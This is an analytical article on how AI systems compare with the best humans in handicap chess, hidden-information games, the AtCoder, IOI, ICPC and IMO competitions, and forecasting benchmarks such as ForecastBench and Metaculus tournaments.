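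Leela, playing without its queen, drew a bullet chess match (about a minute per player) against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The grandmaster Nikita Petrov, with an extra queen and the black pieces, won 21 online games against Leela, drew 15 and lost 79, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the break-even point in blitz (a few minutes per player) at about 2400, close to international master level, so the simple calculation was wrong by roughly 900 points.

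Leela's advantage at chess may shrink in slower games. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem, rated from 1900 to 2463, played it at classical speed, with Leela starting each game without one of its rooks. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. In earlier blitz games with the same handicap, its performance rating against members of the world's top 50 was 2909.

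That is a gap of nearly 600 points, though part of it reflects the choice of opponents, because Leela performs better against stronger ones. If we count only the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is about 500. If extra time helps humans as much when Leela lacks a queen, the break-even point in classical chess would be below 2000, and a grandmaster should win comfortably. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests the original claim holds for slow chess but not for fast chess.

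When Leela plays without a knight, the results also depend heavily on the time control. Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz, which Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* calls a good score because other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman won two games, drew two and lost 14 at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. But in classical games in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game to play (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). Kaufman later estimated that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds in classical chess.

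Leela's lead over the very best humans therefore seems to be worth more than a rook in blitz and less than a knight in classical chess, although the classical estimate relies on few games. Humans need the extra time because they must still play accurately to win with an extra rook. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

A blocked position can also help the human. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, an amateur with an online rating of 2082 posted blitz games in which he had an extra rook, closed the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares. One such game ended in a draw after 125 moves. He drew five of his 14 games, by this or other means, and lost the other nine.

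### Hidden information, several players and real time

Chess and Go suit computers unusually well because there are only two players, both see the whole board, and neither has to act within a fraction of a second. Other games lack some of these features.

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and a player who bluffs too predictably will lose money. The strongest poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, calculates how much better each alternative choice would have done, and then more often makes the choices that would have done better. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat in the long run, even after studying it. This guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players, though programs have also beaten professionals at six-player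 poker.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods like this could be less vulnerable than KataGo's self-play. A related method works in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose tree of possible games is 10^175 times as large as that of Go. But hidden information doesn't automatically protect a program. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic against opponents trained to exploit them. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against these opponents, although the researchers trained only one such opponent for each program.

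The table puts results from these games beside the recent handicap matches.

| Game and program | Human opponents | Conditions | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker: Libratus, 2017 | Four leading professionals | Two players, equal chips at the start of each hand | Won over 120,000 hands |
| Poker: Pluribus, 2019 | Top professionals | Six players, five of them human | Won over 10,000 hands |
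| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2019 | World champions | 17 of more than 100 characters available | Won 2–0 |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | Ranked online players | Camera view, limited rate of actions | Ranked above 99.8% of players |
| Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022 | Online league players | Seven players, five-minute turns | Top 10% of those who played more than one game |
| Stratego: DeepNash, 2022 | Expert online players | Standard game | Won 84% of 50 games |
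| Stratego: Ataraxos, 2025 | One of the most successful players ever | Standard game | Won clearly |
| Chess: Leela, 2025 | Nakamura | Leela without a rook, blitz | Won 9½–4½ |
| Chess: Leela, 2025 | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | Leela without a rook, classical time for humans | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Chess: Leela, 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Leela without a queen, Xiong without a knight, blitz | Lost 20–14 |
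| Go: KataGo, 2026 | Shin Jin-seo | Two-stone handicap, more time for Shin | Lost 2–1 |

Match conditions matter most in the video games. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar played with limits that brought its speed closer to a human's, but its ranking doesn't show that it could beat the champion. In Diplomacy, players use private messages to negotiate alliances, which they often break. Meta's program Cicero did this well enough to beat most players in a league, but that doesn't show how it would do against the best players.

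Leela's operators offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat it over at least 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games against it at three minutes plus one second per move. Xiong was the only one who came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day.

### Language models at chess

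General language models have been far worse at chess than specialised engines. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle site held a chess tournament for them. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800, a beginner's level. By the Elo formula, a 1200-rated player would score about one point in 560,000 games against an engine rated 3500.

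Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence of how well the newest ones play. It does show that a system can be useful for a huge range of tasks and still lose to a decent club player at chess, even after training on thousands of books' worth of text about the game. Stockfish, by contrast, can only play chess. A language model that can run other programs can easily close the gap in chess by running Stockfish and copying its moves.

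### Weaknesses on both sides

KataGo's average strength against ordinary opponents was far above any human's, but its worst-case strength was below an amateur's. Which of the two matters depends on the opponent. The ring attack took about 2,200 days of processor time and required a copy of KataGo to practise on. Someone who plays a strong system once, with no copy and no advance knowledge of its weaknesses, should expect to face its average strength. But after the attack became public, Pelrine and others could use it without repeating that work.

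Humans have exploitable weaknesses too. When Leela plays without a rook, its position is objectively lost, but it wins by finding problems that people handle badly, much as the adversary did against KataGo. Grandmasters do far better against Leela when they have more time, whereas KataGo still lost most of its games to the adversary even with ten million visits per move.

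## Programming and mathematics competitions

Contestants in programming and mathematics competitions work on problems instead of playing against each other, so nobody can set a trap for an AI system the way Pelrine did for KataGo. The problems are new, so neither side can have memorised the answers. The humans are trying hard, and in some competitions they are among the best in the world. Competitions are therefore good evidence of whether AI has passed the best human at difficult intellectual work, but weaker evidence of how large its lead is.

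### The AtCoder finals in 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, holds its World Tour Finals every year for about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers in each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must quickly compute exact answers to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, they all work on one optimisation problem, for which nobody knows the best possible answer, and the program with the highest score wins.

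The heuristic problem in July 2025 was to move robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Contestants could add walls beforehand and sort the robots into groups that moved together. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, thought ten hours was too short to design complicated groups, routes and walls. He put the robots in a single group, sent it along a fixed route and kept adjusting the walls, according to a Korean newspaper profile, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026). At the end he moved any stragglers one by one.

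OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match against the finalists. It led for most of the contest, but Dębiak overtook it and won by about 9.5%, with 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The system finished ahead of the other 11 humans. Dębiak, who once worked on OpenAI's Dota 2 program, cautioned that a single contest couldn't settle much.

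The 2026 heuristic contest lasted two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first, but nobody did. The organisers had chosen a problem that they hoped would suit humans, but OpenAI's system "completely demolished" the human contestants, as Dębiak put it in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). He guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, more than doubling their time, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

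In the algorithm division the next day, 12 human finalists had seven hours to solve five problems. OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to compete in this division a year earlier, Understanding AI reports. This time the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problems C or E, so none solved more than three.

The system won, but it struggled with two of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E some time later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said these two problems were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that in tests on past contests the system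 usually solved everything within an hour. He also said that six months earlier it couldn't have solved most of the 2026 problems.

Different problems were hard for the system and for the humans. The system solved problem C, which none of the 12 finalists solved, about as fast as it usually solves contest problems. But it spent about three hours on problem D, which at least one human solved.

The 2026 finals are probably the clearest case of AI passing the best humans at a difficult intellectual task. The opponents were elite adults. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the matches were public and it had committed itself in advance, so it couldn't have hidden a loss. The score of 8,300 to 4,300 depends on how many points the organisers gave each problem, so it doesn't mean that the system was nearly twice as good.

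### Winning once and winning regularly

An AI system had already won a smaller AtCoder contest in December 2025, when ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, finished ahead of all 804 human participants in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. The problem involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Contestants had to decide which machines to upgrade and when.

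ALE-Agent wrote several programs in parallel, tested them, summarised what had worked and used the summary to write the next ones. It made 4,773 calls, about 20 a minute, to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The total cost was about $1,300. Its first submission, after two hours, put it in first place. It briefly lost the lead to the eventual runner-up, then stayed ahead from about two and a half hours onwards.

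Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world at these contests, had expected language models to struggle with it. ALE-Agent used a method he hadn't anticipated. After reading its logs, Nochide thought humans had still been better at the part of the problem that requires insight from experiments, and that the system had won through an enormous amount of trial and error.

However, ALE-Agent's win over 804 people was its first after many contests. Sakana AI calculates its rating over all of them as 2592, which would rank it 66th among active users. By this measure, it had not passed the best human. An entrant usually a little below the top will sometimes win, and that win will get far more attention than its other results.

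### The informatics olympiad and the ICPC

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming competition for school students. Contestants work alone on six problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, and a program that handles only the easier cases earns partial credit. In 2024 a system by OpenAI scored in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, which goes to roughly the top half. In 2025 only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher than its successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that the 2025 system had the same five hours per day and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the students.

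In August 2026 a system by NVIDIA outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that the system got 535.4 points out of 600, while the best student got 498.27 and the threshold for gold was 361.12. The developers ran it before the problems became public, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. But the run was unofficial and nobody from the IOI supervised it, so the only evidence for these conditions is the developers' own account.

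At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three each shared one computer for five hours and faced 12 problems, with no credit for partial solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12, compared with 11 for the best human team. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest on its ninth submission. Under ICPC rules, each failed attempt at a problem that a team eventually solves adds 20 minutes of penalty time, but penalties only break ties. Since no human team solved all 12, OpenAI's system would still have placed first.

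### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students write proofs for six problems, each worth up to 7 points. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the problems and finished one point short of gold. They took two to three days, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer could check. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit, and each solved five problems for a score of 35. Five students scored a perfect 42.

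The 2025 scores of Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not have the same standing. Google DeepMind was invited to take part, and the olympiad's president confirmed its result in a statement that Dawn (2025) quotes from Google's announcement. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI had not officially entered. A blog post from that July, *IMO 2025* (2025), criticizes even the phrase "officially graded", arguing that asking a couple of individual graders to check solutions is very different from going through channels that all the olympiad's officials have endorsed.

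The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai in July, with 666 students. Huawei announced that its system Celia had scored 42 out of 42, and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, announced the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. Seven students also had perfect scores, so no AI system could do better than tie with the best humans.

Accounts differ on who graded the AI systems. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* claims that both perfect scores came from the same official grading as the students' scores. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* attributes the claim to Xiaohongshu, which said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished the exam, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026)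 describes the grading as a separate process. In *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, 钟 (2026) says the IMO specially invited Huawei, but doesn't say who graded its solutions.

The best support for Xiaohongshu's claim comes from NVIDIA, which reported a much less flattering result. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) says that NVIDIA's system took part officially and that official IMO graders marked all its proofs. It scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold. The organisers therefore seem to have graded AI entries in 2026, and a company that made up a score would risk a public correction from them. Official graders probably gave Xiaohongshu's model 42 points, though this is somewhat less certain for Huawei's.

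The grading was probably not identical to the students', though. A former IMO grader who writes as vEnhance (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the leaders of each national team review their own students' solutions, as do graders from the host country. An AI company has no national team leader to review its system's solutions.

Several other perfect scores are unofficial. Deedy Das, an investor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test of five models. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 otherwise, a second AI model audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem both in its developer's harness and in AutoFyn, the harness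 the report introduces. GPT-5.6 Sol did not get full marks in OpenAI's harness, and the weaker models did not solve problem 3 in any of their 18 runs.

AI graders can also be too generous. NVIDIA's system used AI models to check its own proofs, and at the end of the contest they estimated its score at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave it. Moshkov and colleagues later used a second group of AI graders, which also scored the proofs too high. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, where both groups gave too much credit to proofs that received only one point each from the official graders. The system couldn't solve these two problems, so the AI graders were least reliable on the proofs that most needed an independent check.

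The olympiad's difficulty and mix of topics vary a lot from year to year, so the rise from 35 to 42 doesn't measure how much AI improved between 2025 and 2026. The change since 2024 is easier to interpret, because systems no longer need several days or a human translator.

### Many attempts at once

AI systems in these contests often make hundreds of attempts at a problem and choose among them. NVIDIA's method for programming contests works in rounds:

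1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. Software discards the invalid ones, sorts the rest into ten groups of similar programs and picks one from each group.
3. The system submits these ten programs and learns how many points each earned on each part of the problem.
4. The model uses the scores and the most useful programs to write the next batch.

Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows. Ficek and colleagues tested this method on the 2025 problems, where the threshold for gold was 438.3 points. Their larger model scored 304 on average with one attempt at each problem, and 502 with the full method. Neither score is a fair comparison with humans, because students can also submit 50 programs and learn from the scores, but they can't write a thousand programs for one problem as the full method does.

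Extra attempts help most when the system gets detailed feedback. On the IOI problems, where programs receive partial scores, the larger model improved from 344 points after the first round to 502 after the fifth. On the ICPC problems, where the only feedback is whether a program passed, it went from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. The mathematical olympiad gives no feedback before the final marks, so a system must assess its own proofs, and NVIDIA's system assessed two of its proofs incorrectly.

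That system began each olympiad problem with 384 attempts. Models then graded every proof 16 times and wrote criticisms, which the system used to revise the most promising proofs for up to seven more rounds. It found all six of its submitted proofs within 100 minutes, but the whole run used about 4,800 hours on GB200 processors, NVIDIA's high-end AI chips. Students have nine hours and work by hand. Even with that much computing, the system didn't get a perfect score. It kept working on problem 6 after the deadline and, after more than eight hours in total, found a better solution, which independent mathematicians gave 4 of the 7 points.

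These differences matter little to a company that only wants a good factory schedule, but they change what the results mean. A contest win shows that a model, its harness and a large amount of computing together outperformed a person, which doesn't imply that the model has better ideas.

AI developers also have more control than human contestants over which of their results become public. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that contestants who score zero on an olympiad problem still have their mark published. A company that does badly in an unofficial test can keep the result private. The published record therefore probably makes AI systems look more reliable than they are, although this objection doesn't apply to the AtCoder finals.

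### Problems that somebody has already solved

Every olympiad or programming competition problem has a solution that the organisers have already found and believe a strong contestant could find within hours. Contestants therefore don't have to decide whether a problem is worth attempting, or whether to stop after a month without progress. Mathematicians working on unsolved problems have to make these decisions without knowing whether a solution exists.

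Contest problems also have a precise statement and a strict way to check the answer. Programming contests check answers automatically, often within minutes, which makes ALE-Agent's trial and error possible. But in most software work, part of the job is finding out what the customer wants, and a program that passes every test today may still be hard to change next year. Dębiak expects that even if AI writes all the code, people will still have to define what to build.

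### How far ahead?

The lead in the AtCoder algorithm division is hard to measure because the system reached the maximum score of 8,300 points. Its slow progress on problems D and E suggests that it would not have solved slightly harder problems within seven hours. The perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad give even less evidence of the limits of AI systems. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, says that the olympiad may no longer separate the best models, and recommends the informatics olympiad instead.

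The 2026 informatics olympiad allows a rough measurement of the gap, because neither NVIDIA's system nor the best student got full marks. The system scored 37 points more than the student and 65 below the maximum. The lead is clear but modest. It is over the best school student rather than the best programmer, and it comes from one unsupervised run.

Harder problems would help only up to a point. If all five AtCoder problems had been as hard as E, the organisers would have learned more about the AI system. But every human might have scored zero, and then the organisers couldn't have measured how far behind the humans were.

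Heuristic contests avoid both limits because their scores are open-ended, but the points mean little outside that one problem. Dębiak's lead of 9.5% in 2025 could reflect one good idea or a large difference in skill. His guess that humans would need at least a few more days to match the system in 2026 is easier to interpret. The organisers could test it by letting the finalists keep working until one matched the system's score.

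## Forecasting real-world events

In a forecasting tournament, unlike an olympiad, nobody knows the answers when the contest starts, so an AI system can't have memorised them. But outcomes depend partly on chance, and even an excellent forecaster will sometimes give a 90% probability to something that doesn't happen, so it takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart.

The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, have a proven record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues, superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times.

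### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI against superforecasters. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 report by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the two types of question. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of political violence. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

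Each type counts for half of the final score. Systems on the main leaderboard may use any tools, and for market questions they receive the market's price from about ten days before the deadline.

The benchmark's human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, collected in a single round in July 2024.

AI systems that enter today answer different questions from those superforecasters, and an easy set of questions would improve anybody's Brier score (lower is better). The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

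adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − difficulty

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) traced this calculation through the benchmark's published code. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose the market gives an event 90% and a forecaster gives it 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's squared error is 0.64 and the market's is 0.81, so the adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. If it does happen, the errors are 0.04 and 0.01, and the adjusted score is +0.03. A forecaster whose average is below zero has beaten the market. The institute then adds the same constant to everyone's average, which returns the results to the usual range of Brier scores.

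Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses all the results to estimate the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. Models that answered some of the 2024 questions and some later ones link the superforecasters to newer models. The newest systems have no questions in common with the superforecasters, so any comparison between them depends on these links.

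### From a gap of 0.020 to parity

In October 2025 the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place, from second a year earlier.

GPT-4, from March 2023, had scored 0.131. The improvement of 0.030 between the two models took just under two years, or about 0.016 a year, the same rate that Bastani and colleagues estimated from the best models over time. At that rate, a gap of 0.020 takes 15 months to close. The models would catch up in May 2026 if we count from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or in January 2027 if we count from the October report. The institute's fitted line gave November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

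Three months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported a gap of 0.017 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. At an improvement of 0.016 a year, AI would close that gap in just under 13 months. xAI ran its Grok 4.20 model on the questions in October 2025, so the projected date is again November 2026. The new interval for that date was January 2026 to November 2027.

Grok shared the lead among AI systems with an entry from a startup called Cassi. xAI gave Grok web search and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi's system split each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news, collected forecasts from several models and had another model combine them. If the result was far from the market price, a model reviewed it and could change it. This review improved the score by almost 0.01, more than half the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

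In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

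Parity came about four months before the projection's central date, well inside its interval. The separate projections for the two question types were also a little late. AI systems drew level on dataset questions in May 2026, rather than June, and on market questions at the end of June, rather than in August. Shortly before the October report, the forecaster Nate Silver had guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the top humans, and the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one or two.

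The projection shouldn't get too much credit, though, because its intervals were about two years wide. It also estimated when the two scores would be equal, while parity in the July announcement meant only that the difference was too small to detect, which is an easier standard to meet when the data are noisy. And the October trend came from models with simple prompts and no access to news, while the systems that reached parity had elaborate harnesses. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match the top humans by the end of the year. If he is right, the original projection was almost exactly correct for the kind of model it described.

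### Is the superforecaster baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's teams discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. The company cites earlier research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

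The 2024 superforecaster baseline doesn't become less accurate with age, because the benchmark scores those forecasts on the questions that the superforecasters actually answered. The statistical link between the baseline and today's AI systems does weaken over time, as the institute acknowledges. For market questions, that link is the market price. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, they are harder to beat, and the method underrates newer AI systems; if markets have become less accurate, it overrates them.

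The point about teamwork is stronger. The AI systems don't revise their answers to market questions either, so the comparison is even in that respect, but ForecastBench hasn't tested AI against superforecasters who can talk to each other and keep updating their forecasts. That group is probably the best human baseline available.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the October results made the opposite complaint, that the baseline is too strong. The median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any particular member, so the commenter thought it unfair to compare 39 people with one model. The objection was reasonable for GPT-4.5, but it is weaker now that xAI averages eight forecasts and Cassi combines several models.

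Good Judgment also objects to the questions, pointing out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions from a different source. The institute agrees that dataset questions may favour language models, because they reward looking up a lot of data. It therefore considered Cassi's lead on market questions significant, but that lead means less if many market questions are really dataset questions.

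Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a further objection from superforecasters who answered a survey about the benchmark: new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the baseline by luck. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 5% chance of ranking above them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. By July, however, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results for dataset questions. These submissions aren't independent, since three came from one company and they answered many of the same questions, but luck is a poor explanation for so many.

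The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 in which superforecasters and AI systems would again answer the same questions. It doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

### Copying the market

The most damaging objection is that AI systems may just repeat the market price. Bastani and colleagues noticed this themselves in October 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the price in the prompt. Prediction markets are quite accurate, so copying their prices earns a good score without any forecasting.

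Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. The results use the Brier Index, which the benchmark adopted in March 2026. It equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
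| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models hardly did better than someone who always answers 50%. With it, they did much better, but they would have done better still by copying it. So for ordinary models with simple prompts, the objection is basically correct.

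Copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's result, because a system that only copied would score about 71, or 72 if it looked up the latest price. Dominus found that Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market by a statistically significant amount when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Neither result remains significant after correcting for tests of all 527 entries. Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair here, because other people had singled out these two before the analysis began. The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is much too small to be significant.

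Dominus reports that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, but the test actually uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. This is slightly unfair to the entries, because one that copied the price in its prompt exactly would still score worse than the newer price. On the leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries, or about three quarters, scored the same as or worse than the price in the prompt.

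The superforecasters saw the market prices too. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. A fair comparison should therefore measure how much information each side adds beyond the price, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint by Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that leading models add close to nothing, while the 2024 superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system only matched the market, while superforecasters beat the market. But the test covers very few events, because it began with the November 2024 decision and the bank makes about eight a year.

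### Metaculus: professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids several of these problems in its FutureEval tournaments. It chooses ten professional forecasters for their record on the site and has them answer the same questions as AI systems, which it calls bots. In the early 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best of 173 bots by their results on 198 questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on 99 others.

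If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

For example, if the bots gave the event a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
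| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots assigned about 18% less probability than the professionals to the outcomes that occurred, on a geometric average. In summer 2026, they assigned about 0.3% less (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The bots are now at parity with the professionals, though the professionals still haven't lost a season.

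Until mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up, and a line fitted to the first four seasons would have shown them falling further behind. Metaculus says that harnesses have helped newer models more than earlier ones. In earlier tournaments, one of its own simple bots usually reached the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th.

The best humans look level with AI when compared as teams, but still slightly ahead when compared as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer professionals still took the top four places. Averaging forecasts helps the bots more, probably because the professionals have already read each other's forecasts and so have less to gain from it.

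### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Cup lasts about four months, anyone can enter, and new questions appear every week. That season's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to people who hadn't been on board. Forecasters can change their answers, and those who are closest to the truth for longest get the most points.

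These rules suit a bot, which can check the news on every question every day. They also make the number of entrants misleading. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of its simple bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, but also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. The other 500 entrants, who had answered fewer, all finished below it.

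Jeffrey Liang, who built the system that won the Cup, told reporters that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His system beat four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them. With many bots competing, one win could be luck, but an AI system from the startup Preseen came third the previous season.

Still, the strongest forecasters don't necessarily enter the Cup. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, says in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe and that people often rely on it because they lack time for a full analysis. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election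 results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Cup doesn't settle either prediction, because entrants compete as individuals, and the community's combined forecast is usually better than almost any individual's. The tournaments against the professionals are a better test of the second prediction, and in those the bots have matched the professionals about a year before the projected date but haven't surpassed them.

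Some startups point to their trading profits instead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are the companies' own claims, and people whose bots lost money don't usually announce it. Turning $35 into $2 million means doubling the money almost 16 times, which requires very large bets relative to the funds available, so luck probably played a part even if the forecasts were good. According to the newspaper report on the Cup, the $100,000 Kalshi portfolio of FutureSearch, the company in fifth place, had grown by a more modest 6% since June.

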